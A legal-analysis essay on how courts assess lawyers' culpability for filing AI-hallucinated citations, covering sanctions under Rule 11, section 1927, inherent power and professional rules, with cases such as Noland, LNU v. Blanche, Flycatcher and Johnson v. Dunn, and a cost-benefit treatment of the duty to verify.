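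Neither change is close to adoption. *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana, 2026) lists the federal rule amendments open for comment from August 2026 to February 2027. They include four civil rules, but not Civil Rule 11. The "Rule 11" on the list is a criminal rule about pleas.

### Section 1927 and inherent power

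Besides Rule 11, US judges can use Section 1927 of Title 28 of the United States Code, under which a lawyer who "multiplies the proceedings in any case unreasonably and vexatiously" may have to personally pay the other side's excess costs and legal fees. The statute targets needless litigation, so it is a poor fit for a single false citation that everyone ignores, but a good fit when the lawyer defends the citation through three more rounds of filings. The conduct must be vexatious as well as unreasonable, and courts disagree about whether vexatiousness requires bad faith or something less, such as recklessness.

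In *Parker v. Costco* (2025), a court in Washington State imposed a $3,000 penalty on a lawyer over fake citations. It used section 1927 rather than Rule 11 to make the plaintiff's side pay what Costco had spent answering a motion to strike, so a single episode can require findings under two tests.

Inherent power is a court's authority to control its own proceedings without any statute or rule. In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the US Supreme Court allowed judges to use it to shift legal fees onto someone who has acted in bad faith or vexatiously. Courts generally require bad faith before punishing a lawyer this way, and again they differ on whether recklessness is enough. Inherent power is useful where Rule 11 does not apply, such as in discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence.

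Judges sometimes base a single sanction on several sources of authority. In *ByoPlanet v. Johansson* (2025), a Florida federal court ordered a lawyer who had misused AI across four related cases to pay the defendants' lawyers $85,567.75. The court relied on Rule 11, section 1927, its inherent power and local rules. This approach protects an order on appeal, since one basis may survive if another fails. It also makes the order less useful as a precedent, because later judges cannot easily tell whether negligence alone would have led to the same payment.

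### The professional duties of US lawyers

Appellate Rule 46 lets a federal court of appeals suspend or disbar a lawyer from practising before it for "conduct unbecoming a member of the court's bar". The Ninth Circuit's own rule also covers breaches of professional conduct rules and allows lesser penalties. Neither rule specifies a mental state, so in *LNU* the required mental state depended on which duty each lawyer had breached.

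The court found that Mike Sethi, who had signed the briefs, had breached his duties of competence and diligence by failing to read the cases cited in them. California's rules forbid a lawyer to fail in either duty intentionally, recklessly, with gross negligence or repeatedly, so a single act of ordinary carelessness is not a breach. The court did not specify which of these four applied to Sethi or decide what he had believed about the cases when he filed the briefs. It did not find that William Rounds, who argued the appeal but had not signed the briefs, had breached either duty. It found that both men had breached the duty of candour when they explained the errors.

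California's candour rule forbids a lawyer to "knowingly" make a false statement to a court, and defines knowledge as actual knowledge, which a court may infer from circumstances. Rounds told the judges three times that AI was not used. He may not have known then that it had been, but the court reasoned that he could not have known that his denial was true, since he admitted minutes later that AI might have been used. By speaking as if he were certain, he misstated his own knowledge. This reasoning makes actual knowledge much easier to prove, because people usually know when they are guessing.

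Sethi also failed to meet the duty to correct earlier false statements. In another case, he asked to replace two invented citations with real ones and described the originals only as errors. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not a correction because he had not told the court that the original cases did not exist. A lawyer who innocently cited a fake case can therefore still breach the duty of candour after learning the truth.

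A separate California rule forbids lawyers to "knowingly misquote" an authority, and the court suggested in a footnote that unchecked use of tools known to be unreliable could break it. That is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires actual knowledge, because knowing that a chatbot sometimes invents quotations supports recklessness at most. If courts adopt the suggestion, "knowingly" will mean something close to "recklessly" for lawyers who use AI. The same order already blurs the distinction, since it says the lawyers made false statements "knowingly or recklessly" under a rule that mentions only knowledge.

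### India

In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the Supreme Court of India described the misconduct as citing AI-generated precedents without verification, and did not ask about knowledge, recklessness or intention. This is close to negligence in substance, but a tribunal would not have to ask what a reasonable advocate would have done, because the court has already decided that a reasonable advocate checks. An advocate who did not know that a colleague's list of cases came from a chatbot would apparently be guilty too.

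It is less clear whether an advocate who did check, and was still misled, would be liable. The phrase "without verification" suggests not. But later in the same paragraph the judges declared "zero tolerance" for citing or relying on fake material, and left the phrase out. Read literally, that would be strict liability. The judges did not have to choose between these readings, because no advocate was facing discipline.

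The ruling is strict about decisions that rest on fake precedents. It makes no difference whether the judge who relied on them was deceived, careless or dishonest, and even "an iota" of fake material is enough. The judges compared hallucinated precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, which explains why they set no minimum amount. They called such a decision "no decision" but also held that it has to be set aside, so in practice someone must still notice the problem and challenge it.

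An iota test can harm a party who did nothing wrong. The bank lost an order in its favour because of research that, by the bank's account, the tribunal had done itself. The test also gives losing parties a reason to search old judgments for a single bad quotation, even one the judge could have removed without changing the reasoning. A narrower rule would have preserved decisions that their real authorities support, but appeal courts would then have had to guess how much a fake authority had influenced the judge.

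The court told the Bar Council of India to draw up rules, which could still make the penalty depend on what an advocate knew, even though the finding of misconduct does not.

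## How negligence is found: the duty to check

When a rule requires reasonable conduct, the court has to decide how much checking a reasonable lawyer would have done. The California Court of Appeal gave the clearest answer in *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025). Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, had sued the owners of two Los Angeles properties over her pay and lost without a trial. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, appealed.

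Mostafavi wrote the first drafts of his briefs himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and ran the results through other AI platforms to look for errors. He then filed the enhanced versions without reading them. The opening brief contained 23 case quotations, and 21 of them were fabricated. Mostafavi said he had not known that AI tools often invent legal sources, and the judges accepted this. They still ordered him to pay $10,000, which they called a conservative sum because he said he had not intended the errors and had expressed remorse.

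The judges wrote that no court filing should contain a citation that the lawyer responsible for submitting it "has not personally read and verified". The Ninth Circuit quoted this in *LNU*. Another appeal court also quoted it when explaining that even one fake case can justify sanctions, in a decision summarised by the State Bar of Michigan. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) describes a $7,500 penalty for a brief with fabricated quotations and misstated cases. As in *LNU*, the penalty did not depend on whether the lawyer had used AI.

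The word "personally" makes this rule stricter than it first appears. Presumably many senior lawyers sign briefs after a junior has checked the citations, and read literally, the rule puts them all in breach. The Ninth Circuit held that delegating the check was no excuse, but the graduates in *LNU* were supposed to be checking their own work. Neither court had to decide whether a partner could rely on a careful, independent check by a qualified colleague.

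### What the check involves

A citation can be wrong in three ways, and Mostafavi's briefs contained all three. The simplest is that the source does not exist. Mostafavi accused the opposing lawyer of lying about a road accident to delay the trial, and cited "Goldstine v. Liberty Mutual" in support, but the case appears to be invented. A quick database search usually exposes this kind of error.

The source may also be real but not contain the quoted words, so checking a quotation requires a text search. Mostafavi attributed the phrase "frivolous litigation tactics" to *Heckert v. MacDonald*, a real decision in which neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears.

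Finally, a real source may not support the point. Mostafavi cited *Peake v. Underwood* to support the claim that a second motion to end a case early is frivolous without new facts or law, but *Peake* does not discuss second motions. A skim would have caught that, but other such errors require careful reading. According to the Ninth Circuit, one of the most common mistakes legal AI tools make is presenting a rejected argument as the court's holding. A text search will find the words in the decision, but only someone who reads the surrounding pages will see whose argument it was. The judges called it the "bare minimum" to check that a case is real and discusses the issue, and said a competent lawyer must also "read and reason".

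Courts sometimes recommend less than this. WSBA's *Parade of Horribles*, an article from Washington's state bar association, describes *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a 2025 federal case in Oregon about a family winery. Three briefs for the plaintiffs contained 15 invented cases and eight fabricated quotations. The court found that the lawyers had not used a citator, a service that tracks cases and how later courts have treated them, and stressed that using one was the obvious solution. A citator would have caught the invented cases but not necessarily the fabricated quotations.

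Showing that some other, uncited case would have supported the point does not help the lawyer. Mostafavi tried this, and the California Court of Appeal replied that finding the authorities was his job.

*Noland* also raised the question of whether opponents have to check. The judges refused the other side's request for legal fees, partly because its lawyers had not alerted the court to the fakes and seemed to have learned of them from the court. The law library at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) called this an unexpected twist. The refusal does not establish a duty to check, since the judges did not criticise the opponents for missing the fakes. The opponents had also submitted no evidence of their fees, which was a more ordinary reason to refuse.

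### Ignorance of the risk

A lawyer who does not know that chatbots invent cases might be negligent for not knowing this, or for citing cases without reading them. *Noland* rests mainly on the second ground. The duty to read what one cites is older than AI and applies equally to cases supplied by a law clerk, so even a lawyer who believed that ChatGPT was infallible should have read the cases.

But the judges also thought Mostafavi should have known. They cited newspaper coverage of *Mata* from May and June 2023, and guidance from that November in which the State Bar of California told lawyers to "critically review, validate, and correct" AI output. A note to the state's professional rules also requires lawyers to keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology.

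Courts have become less patient about this as warnings have spread. In 2023, Schwartz could still say that no prominent case had come before his. By September 2025, the California judges could list more than two years of warnings. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit wrote in *Fletcher* that if ignorance of the risk had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". Elrod noted that one public database by then listed 239 US cases in which lawyers had filed hallucinated material.

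The formal rules hardly changed over this period, but how much a court could expect a reasonable lawyer to know did change. The Fifth Circuit had considered making everyone certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. Many commenters objected that existing rules already required accuracy, and the court dropped the proposal.

### The New Mexico murder appeal

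Santa Fe lawyer Stephen Aarons took on the appeal of Oscar Renee Sandoval, who had received a life sentence for murdering the mother of his children. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". He filed the resulting brief without verifying it.

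In September 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court held a lawyer in contempt over a ChatGPT brief. According to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), the brief contained testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, two of them police officers. It also attributed false testimony to three real people and misrepresented two of the court's own decisions.

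Aarons had misunderstood what the tool does. He had supplied the trial record himself, and someone new to chatbots might well expect a summary to contain only what was in the original. But a language model predicts plausible text even when it is summarising, so it can add things that are not in the document. Murder trials usually involve police officers and descriptions of the killer's clothes, which may be why ChatGPT invented both.

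Aarons called it "an honest mistake", and one of the errors supports him. The brief attributed false testimony to a real person, Danny Stanton, that Sandoval had threatened him. A defence lawyer who was making up evidence is unlikely to have invented testimony that hurt the defence.

Justice C. Shannon Bacon asked Aarons whether he watched the news, and the bench also remarked that a 13-year-old nephew knew about hallucinations. Both remarks reflect an objective test, but Aarons's own account gives a simpler basis for finding negligence. Olaque (2026), in *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court*, quotes him saying he "didn't check the transcript against the summary". He had the transcript, so he could have discovered without any legal research that four of the witnesses were imaginary.

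The court held Aarons in direct contempt and fined him $5,000. In England, where negligence is not enough for contempt, a court might have treated him as merely incompetent. It is hard to tell how much of the New Mexico finding rests on carelessness alone, because he also admitted that he had not told his client about the false material or the proceedings against him. The order is nonprecedential, so it does not bind later courts.

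### What a check is worth

The courts state the duty to check without qualification. A formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose helps to test whether that duty is reasonable. Under the Hand test, someone is negligent for skipping a precaution if its burden would have been less than the expected loss it would prevent, meaning the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

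Suppose, for illustration, that a brief has 30 citations, each with an independent 2% chance of being false, and that checking each one takes five minutes at $300 an hour. The chance that all 30 are correct is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55%, so the chance of at least one error is about 45%. Checking them all takes 150 minutes and costs $750. If the check catches every error, it is worth doing when filing a brief with at least one error would cause a loss of more than about $1,650 ($750 divided by the 45% chance).

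The result depends heavily on the error rate. The table's first row uses the fabrication rate that Liu and colleagues found for GPT-5.1. The other rates are hypothetical.

| Chance that each citation is false | Chance of at least one error in 30 | Loss above which a $750 check is worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.57% | 87% | $860 |
| 2% | 45% | $1,650 |
| 1% | 26% | $2,900 |
| 0.1% | 3% | $25,000 |
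| 0.01% | 0.3% | $250,000 |

Losses in real cases often exceed $1,650. In *Couvrette*, the judge fined the lead lawyer $15,500 and awarded the other side its legal fees for two rounds of briefing. The plaintiffs also lost their claims permanently, because the evidence suggested that one of them had helped produce the fakes. In an Alabama case, *Ibach v. Stewart*, the clients lost their appeal in a trust dispute, according to the title of ElderLawAnswers' *Appeal of Trust Dispute Dismissed for Fake AI Citations*. The loss can also be small. WSBA contrasts *Couvrette* with another Oregon case, *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, in which a law firm promptly admitted to two fake citations and took remedial steps that satisfied the court.

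The Hand test counts losses to everyone, which matters because the fine alone may be too low to make checking worthwhile. The Oregon Court of Appeals charges $500 to $1,000 for each hallucinated citation, according to ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*. In the 2% example, a brief would contain 0.6 false citations on average. Even if the court caught every one, the expected fine would be $300 to $600, less than the $750 cost of checking.

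Other people bear much of the remaining loss. Caballero-Daltrey's *In Re Estate of Acciavatti* describes a man without a lawyer who filed a brief containing fabricated citations. His opponent had to identify them, respond to the brief and attend a hearing. The court rejected the man's argument that he should escape sanctions because he had no lawyer. Such filings also take up judges' time. In a message quoted by the Oregon Judicial Department, Oregon's chief appellate judge, Erin Lagesen, called them "a significant drain on court resources".

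Five minutes is also optimistic, because it is enough time to confirm that a case exists and search for a quotation, but not to read a long decision. If reading takes half an hour per case, the job costs $4,500, and at a 2% error rate it is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than about $9,900. So the Hand test supports a quick check of every citation in almost any dispute, but full reading only when more is at stake.

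*Noland* requires lawyers to read the cases in full regardless of the stakes. The best defence of this rule is that lawyers must read the cases to argue from them, as well as to catch AI errors, so only part of the $4,500 is the cost of catching hallucinations.

### Typographical errors

Careful people also make typing mistakes, and the Ninth Circuit accepted in *LNU* that a minor typographical error in a citation does not always break the rules. But it did not believe the lawyers' claim that "Lay v. Holder, 729 F.3d 962", dated 2013, was a typing mistake for *Lai v. Holder*, 764 F.3d 1098, from 2014. A typing mistake could easily explain the wrong letter in the name, but the volume, page and year were also wrong, and the real *Lai* did not support the brief's point.

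That last problem is probably the most useful test, because correcting a mistyped citation to a case someone has read leads to a case that supports the sentence. If the software invented the case, the lawyer has to search for the real case with the nearest name, which may not support the sentence.

Misplaced quotations are harder to classify. One quotation in the *LNU* briefs was real but came from a different decision, and the court held that it still broke the rules. The judges noted that citations can end up in the wrong place when someone rearranges sentences, but the lawyers had not offered that explanation, so the court did not decide what difference it would have made. An honest mix-up may therefore still be a breach, though perhaps not one that deserves a penalty.

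### Whether better tools will relax the duty

The last row of the table suggests an objection to *Noland*. If a tool got only one citation in 10,000 wrong, a lawyer would be spending $750 to avoid a 0.3% chance of an error. Lawyers already rely on published law reports without comparing them with the judges' originals, and nobody calls that negligent. Courts also raised the standard as knowledge of the risk spread, so it seems consistent to lower it if the risk shrinks.

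The usual reply is that rarer errors are harder to notice and just as harmful. Elrod quotes the legal scholar Jane Bambauer, who wrote in 2023 that hallucinations become "all the more insidious and harder to guard against" as models improve. Someone who has checked 500 citations without finding a mistake will probably check the next one less carefully. Opposing lawyers do not reliably catch the errors either. In Mostafavi's case, they apparently missed 21 fabricated quotations in a single brief.

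Unnoticed errors can also spread. Mixon (2026) warns in *Citation Laundering* that fake cases gain legitimacy as they pass through real legal documents. In India, an appeal tribunal repeated fake authorities from the decision it was reviewing.

This reply is only partly convincing. If errors become rarer but no more harmful, the expected loss still falls. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.2% raises the loss needed to justify a $750 check from $1,650 to about $12,900, so each bad brief would have to do roughly eight times as much harm for the duty to stay the same. That is possible, because an unnoticed error can decide a case and then mislead later courts, but it is a guess. And if errors are harder to notice, finding them takes longer, which makes the check more expensive and weakens the case for requiring it.

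Checking that each cited case exists would still be worthwhile if fabrications became much rarer. Looking up a case might take 30 seconds, or $75 for all 30 citations. Even if only one citation in 1,000 were fabricated, the lookups would be worthwhile if a fake case would cost more than about $2,500. The objection is stronger against reading every case in full, at least for cases cited on minor points.

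To rely on a tool's accuracy, a lawyer would also need evidence about that tool and that type of task. A sales representative's assurance, like the one in *Hill v. Workday*, would not be enough. Aarons seems to have assumed that summarising a transcript was safe.

A lawyer's signature on a filing certifies that the lawyer has checked it, so signing an unchecked filing is a false certification even if excellent evidence shows that the software is accurate. To let lawyers rely on software without checking its output, courts would have to change what a signature certifies.

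## How recklessness is found: a known risk ignored

A lawyer who files a fake citation without reading it is negligent even if he never considered the risk that it was fake. A court can call him reckless only if it finds that he was aware of the risk and filed anyway. People rarely admit to that, so judges infer it, mostly from what others had told the lawyer before he filed and from what he did next.

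### Three filings in *Flycatcher*

Steven Feldman had plenty of warnings. According to Judge Failla, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), he represented Affable, one of many businesses that a toy company had sued in New York for trademark infringement. In June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Two days later Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed him a list of errors in the brief, including at least thirteen cases that did not exist. Feldman blamed the loss of a database subscription and asked MacMull to check the corrected draft. MacMull refused and told the court.

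Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not sanction him. His answer attributed to *Mata* a quotation that came from an article on a law firm's website. In July she told him that he had to know how to verify a case without AI. Three weeks later he submitted another brief that cited a non-existent case, although earlier in the same lawsuit he had correctly cited the real case he meant.

At the hearing, Feldman said he had not had time to visit a bar association library, where he could have used a full legal database. He had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review instead. When Failla said that a quarter of his cases were hallucinations, he corrected her, saying it was 14 out of 60.

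She found that Feldman had acted in bad faith because he "knew, or consciously avoided learning" that the cases he cited were not valid law. She entered default judgment against Affable, which lost without a trial. She made no finding that Affable knew about the citations, but the law generally holds clients to what their lawyers do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) says Affable's remedy is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice.

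Precedent in New York's federal courts requires subjective bad faith, so Failla relied on wilful blindness rather than recklessness. Wilful blindness usually concerns a particular fact, such as whether a given case exists. Failla found more broadly that Feldman knew, or was aware of a high probability, that using AI as he did would produce faulty citations. This is much easier to prove. If each of 60 citations had an independent 2% chance of being false, any one of them would very probably be sound, but the chance that at least one was false would be about 70%. A lawyer who understood this could be wilfully blind to the presence of false citations in the brief, even though he would be at most reckless about any particular one.

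Failla also found that Feldman knew of the risk when he wrote the first brief, before MacMull or the court had warned him. She did not say what proved this. The three rounds of AI review may have proved it, since people don't usually check a brief three times unless they suspect it could contain errors.

### What proves that someone knew

An opponent's warning or a court order proves knowledge only from the day the lawyer receives it. *Beyond the Mirage* (2026), an article from the New York State Bar Association, describes a mortgage appeal, *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, in which the borrower's opening brief cited six invented cases. After the bank's lawyers pointed this out, the borrower's lawyer cited more invented cases, including in a reply brief that acknowledged "a serious error", bringing the total to 23 fake citations. The first six could have been careless, but that is hard to believe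 of the later ones.

Training and office policies can prove that a person knew of the risk from the start. In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a Mississippi case in the same article, a junior lawyer had attended a course on AI ethics but still used the chatbot Grok for research and drafting without checking its output. Her firm later restricted AI use to a single program. It then emerged that she had broken that policy and drafted at least ten filings containing hallucinations.

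Repeated bad filings are ambiguous evidence of recklessness unless the person had a warning or some training, because someone who has never heard of hallucinations may make the same mistake ten times out of ignorance. After a warning, even one more bad filing is strong evidence that the person ignored a known risk.

The best evidence is often what people say about themselves. The lawyer in *Billups* told the court, "I was lazy", which is close to an admission of recklessness, because people who skip a check out of laziness generally know they are skipping it. But her statement does not show how likely she thought it was that the citations were false.

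The same kinds of evidence can help a lawyer. ComplexDiscovery's *A lawyer fed AI citations to his own regulator* describes *Benjamin v. State*, in which a Maryland appeals court decided in August 2026 not to refer a lawyer for discipline. The brief predated the state's leading decision on AI and contained no invented cases, and the lawyer had tried to correct it before the other side responded.

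### *Johnson v. Dunn*

The law firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of Alabama's prisons against a prisoner's claim. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), William Cranford drafted two routine motions and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. Cranford checked the additions for typos and grammar, then filed both motions. William Lunsford, the head of their practice group, had skimmed one motion and not read the other. The prisoner's lawyers found five false citations.

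There was good evidence that Reeves knew the risk. In June 2023 the firm emailed all its lawyers that a language model's output could look "perfectly researched and logical" and still be wholly inaccurate. Its policy required lawyers to get written permission before using such tools for research, and then to check the output fully. Reeves admitted that he had known about the restrictions and had not complied.

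Cranford and Lunsford did not know that Reeves had used ChatGPT, but Judge Anna Manasco still found that the conduct of all three was "tantamount to bad faith". In a passage quoted by Xira, she wrote that lawyers who sign motions must know that "they risk serious sanctions when they make no effort" to ensure that the motions are truthful. But recklessness about a falsehood requires awareness that the statement may be false, not just awareness of the risk of sanctions. Cranford said that he did not normally check citations his supervisors added, and Lunsford said he would not have expected Cranford to check them. Under the *Model Penal Code*, this looks more like negligence. Judge Aycock also called it negligence in *Withers*, where local counsel had not reviewed their colleagues' filings.

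In *Reasonable or Overreach*, Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), a retired judge and a law professor, make a similar objection. They argue that judges should assess each lawyer's knowledge and role separately, and doubt that relying on an experienced partner's edits amounts to recklessness. They question whether even Reeves acted in bad faith, since he admitted his error immediately and the other side suffered little harm. Their argument is convincing for Cranford and Lunsford but weaker for Reeves. His apology and the limited harm are good reasons for a lighter penalty, but they do not change what he knew when he added the citations.

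Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to send her order to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases. She did not sanction the firm, because it had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct", according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers off the case*. The firm's policy helped to clear it but made Reeves's position worse.

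### Worse than recklessness

In March 2026 a judge in another Alabama federal court found that the conduct of the plaintiff's lawyer in *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort* went beyond recklessness and amounted to bad faith. According to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, the lawyer had filed several pleadings with fabricated citations and false statements of law, which he neither verified nor corrected. The lawyer had to pay his opponents more than $55,000 in legal fees, and the judge recommended that the state bar find him incompetent to practise law.

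The findings of incompetence and bad faith are hard to reconcile, because incompetence suggests that the lawyer could not do better and bad faith suggests that he chose not to. The finding of bad faith may be practical, since the judge relied partly on the court's inherent power and courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough to use it. Finding bad faith avoids that dispute.

The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes an order about a lawyer named Watkins, whose conduct more clearly went beyond recklessness. The judge accepted that he might have filed an unchecked draft under stress. That alone might have been negligent or reckless, but his misconduct had gone on for months and included false statements and a refusal to accept responsibility, so the judge described his misrepresentations as "at a minimum, knowing".

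### Kumar and the second set of errors

Abhishek Kumar, a foreign lawyer registered in England, used AI to defend himself against a prosecution by his regulator, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). The SRA was prosecuting him because a criminal court had convicted him of knowingly employing someone who had no right to work. *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026), which the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal published in September, was the tribunal's first case about a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings.

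Kumar filed his defence on March 12, 2026. On April 8 the SRA told him that it contained false citations, referred him to the High Court's judgment in *Ayinde* and asked whether he had used AI. He replied the next day, admitting that he had and offering corrections. He had written this reply with AI too, and it contained new errors, including quotations that the SRA could not find in the cases. When the SRA asked again, he admitted this too and said he lacked the expertise to verify what the AI produced.

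The SRA did not allege dishonesty. Kumar variously attributed his errors to incompetence, "technological negligence" and recklessness, presumably because all three sounded less serious than deceit. The tribunal did not choose between these labels. It found that he had started using AI "without giving any proper thought to the consequences", which sounds like negligence. The March filing may have been merely careless, but the April email was in effect more than that, because he repeated the errors after the SRA had explained them. The tribunal gave "very substantial weight" to the repetition and judged his culpability to be very high because of it.

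The tribunal struck him off the register and said it would have done so for either the conviction or the AI errors alone. It also rejected two of his excuses, that *Ayinde* applied only to solicitors and that he had not known about recent warnings. As a regulated lawyer, he had to meet the profession's standards whether or not he had kept up with them. This objective test is enough to establish a breach but not recklessness.

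This was a severe outcome for errors less blatant than Feldman's. All four cases the tribunal discusses from his defence exist, although its summary refers to "non-existent cases". He gave wrong citations for two and misdescribed the others. The tribunal accepted that typing errors in citations were not serious enough to be misconduct. Its own judgment gives two different numbers for one of the cases, *SRA v James*.

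### Inferring knowledge from an unreliable source

Each of these decision-makers had some evidence about the particular lawyer. The California Court of Appeal's *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (2026) raises the question of whether a court can infer knowledge from the source's unreliability.

Joan Torres Campos wanted shared custody of a dog called Kyra, but his former partner, Leslie Munoz, did not. Munoz's cousin, Roxanne Bonar, represented her for free. They relied on a supposed California Supreme Court decision, "Marriage of Twigg", which Munoz had found in a Reddit article by a blogger and animal rescuer. Torres's own lawyer then copied the citation into the order she drafted for the trial court to sign. Bonar cited the case again on appeal, and later said she had assumed it was sound because it was already in the court's records.

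That explanation was at least possible until Torres's side told the appeal court that "Twigg" was invented. Bonar replied that it was a "legitimate California Supreme Court case", accused her opponent of incompetence, and supplied a decision date and two more citations, all false. None of these details came from the Reddit article. She eventually conceded that they might have come from AI.

The judges fined Bonar $5,000. They inferred that she had "knowingly and unreasonably" broken the rules because her conduct "involves an inherent risk" of citing false law and she had persisted after learning of the problem. The judges therefore did not hold that unchecked use of an unreliable source is enough by itself to prove knowledge. Her persistence was also one of their two reasons for fining her more than lawyers in earlier cases.

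The judges also probably did not need this inference to fine Bonar, because the court rule they applied allows sanctions for any "unreasonable" violation. And they inferred that she had knowingly broken the rules, which is not quite the same as knowing that "Twigg" was fake. A lawyer can knowingly cite a case she has not read while believing that it exists.

The Ninth Circuit has since taken the idea further. In its *LNU* footnote on knowingly misquoting an authority, the court cites the California decision as support, but says only that unchecked AI use means the duty "could be implicated", and doesn't mention the persistence. The judges were more careful in the main text, where they treated the lawyers' habit of filing unread cases as an "inherent risk" but also relied on how implausible the typing-error story was. They inferred that the lawyers knew their later explanation was false, not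 that they had known the cases were fake when they filed the brief.

### Whether general awareness makes every unchecked use reckless

By 2026, almost all lawyers must have heard that chatbots invent cases. If recklessness means ignoring a known risk, and everyone knows about this one, then every unchecked use now seems reckless rather than merely negligent.

There are good reasons to accept this. Judges can find that a lawyer knew of a risk without a confession, and when nearly everyone in the profession knows of it, this lawyer probably did too. The risk in a long brief is also substantial, and lawyers rarely have an excuse for not looking the cases up. The NYSBA article concludes that lawyers "are now charged with the requisite knowledge".

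But being "charged with" knowledge means that a court treats someone as knowing a fact whether or not they did, which amounts to negligence. General awareness of the risk can be evidence that a particular person knew of it, but it cannot replace that knowledge. Otherwise, a lawyer who should have known would be as culpable as Feldman, whom the judge had told directly.

Courts have not settled the matter. NYSBA describes *McCarthy v. DEA*, a 2026 case in which the judges of a federal appeal court disagreed about how to treat a lawyer who had filed misleading summaries and erroneous citations. The majority only reprimanded the lawyer, because the court had not yet cautioned lawyers in its region about unchecked AI research. A dissenting judge thought no warning was necessary. In England, Solicitor News reports that Judge Grimshaw referred two solicitors to the SRA but declined to start contempt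 proceedings, because there was not enough evidence that they had acted knowingly rather than negligently or recklessly.

Even if every lawyer knows that AI invents cases, some filings that aren't properly checked are still only negligent. Cranford and the local counsel in *Withers* did not know that their colleagues had used AI. Stephen Aarons, in the New Mexico murder appeal, seems to have thought it was safe to have AI summarize a transcript he had supplied. Other lawyers check their citations badly and miss a misdescribed holding. A lawyer can also know that AI invents cases but fail to think of it at the time. A real lapse of this kind is negligence, although a judge might reasonably doubt that a lawyer who had just pasted in ten citations from a chatbot had forgotten the risk.

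The most sensible approach is probably to presume that a lawyer who personally uses a chatbot for research knows it can invent cases, and to let the lawyer rebut this with evidence. Most direct, unchecked use by lawyers would then be reckless. The presumption would not apply to a colleague who did not know about the AI, and it would be harder to justify for people without legal training. Official warnings will strengthen the presumption. According to ComplexDiscovery, the SRA warned everyone it regulates on August 17, 2026 that relying on AI output would not be a suitable defence.

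Better AI tools could weaken the case for recklessness. If only one citation in 10,000 were false, a lawyer who knew this and skipped the check would be aware of a risk, but the risk might not be substantial. He could still be breaching his duty to read what he cites, but it would be hard to call him reckless.

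## How deliberate falsehood is found

Courts seldom find that a lawyer knew a case was fake when he cited it. He usually hasn't looked the case up, so his conduct is better described as negligent or reckless. Findings of deliberate falsehood mostly concern what he says after someone questions the filing. If a judge asks whether he used AI or read the cases, he generally knows the answer, because the question is about his own conduct. In *Mata*, the finding against Schwartz rested on an affidavit he drafted weeks after the filing for his colleague LoDuca to swear.

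The same pattern appeared in Colorado that year. According to Law360's *Colo. Atty Suspended For Using 'Sham' ChatGPT Case Law* (2023), Zachariah Crabill cited cases from ChatGPT in a motion and discovered before the hearing that they were wrong or fictitious. He did not alert the court, and he told the judge that an intern had made the errors. He was suspended for 366 days, but would serve only 90 if he completed two years of probation.

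Without such a lie, the label tends to be milder. A Los Angeles lawyer filed appellate briefs full of hallucinated quotations, and in February 2026 the State Bar Court of California approved the discipline he had agreed to. *Calif. Atty Agrees To Discipline From State Bar Over AI Errors* (Konnath, 2026) quotes the court's finding that he had acted "recklessly and with gross negligence".

### The typing errors in *LNU v. Blanche*

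*LNU* contains the fullest reasoning about a later explanation. Mike Sethi, whose firm handles mostly immigration cases, had signed an opening brief for three asylum seekers. The brief cited two cases that do not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". Both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to decide the appeal without a hearing, but the judges refused. William Rounds, who was to argue the appeal, found the two bad citations while preparing for the hearing and told Sethi.

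Sethi then filed a motion to correct the brief, calling the citations "typographical errors" and asking to replace them with two real cases, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. The brief had used "Eduardo" mainly to argue that reports on conditions in a country can corroborate an applicant's fear of persecution. *Udo* mentions such reports once, describing those in an earlier case as having "little probative value". *Udo* does support a second, routine point about the standard of review.

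*Lai* was a worse fit, because the brief had cited "Lay" for a rule about affidavits, which *Lai* does not mention. Sethi therefore also asked in his motion to change "affidavits" to "corroboration", but *Lai* does not support that version either. He overlooked a second place in the brief where "Lay" followed a reference to affidavits.

At the hearing in October 2025, Rounds told the judges that the citations were "somewhat garbled". He said he was "not sure" why, but that it looked like a copying error "or something like that". The judges asked whether AI might be responsible, and he denied three times that anyone had used it. Under further questioning, he conceded it was "possible" that the person who drafted the brief had used it. Going by the recording times in the court's order, he conceded this about 90 seconds after his first denial.

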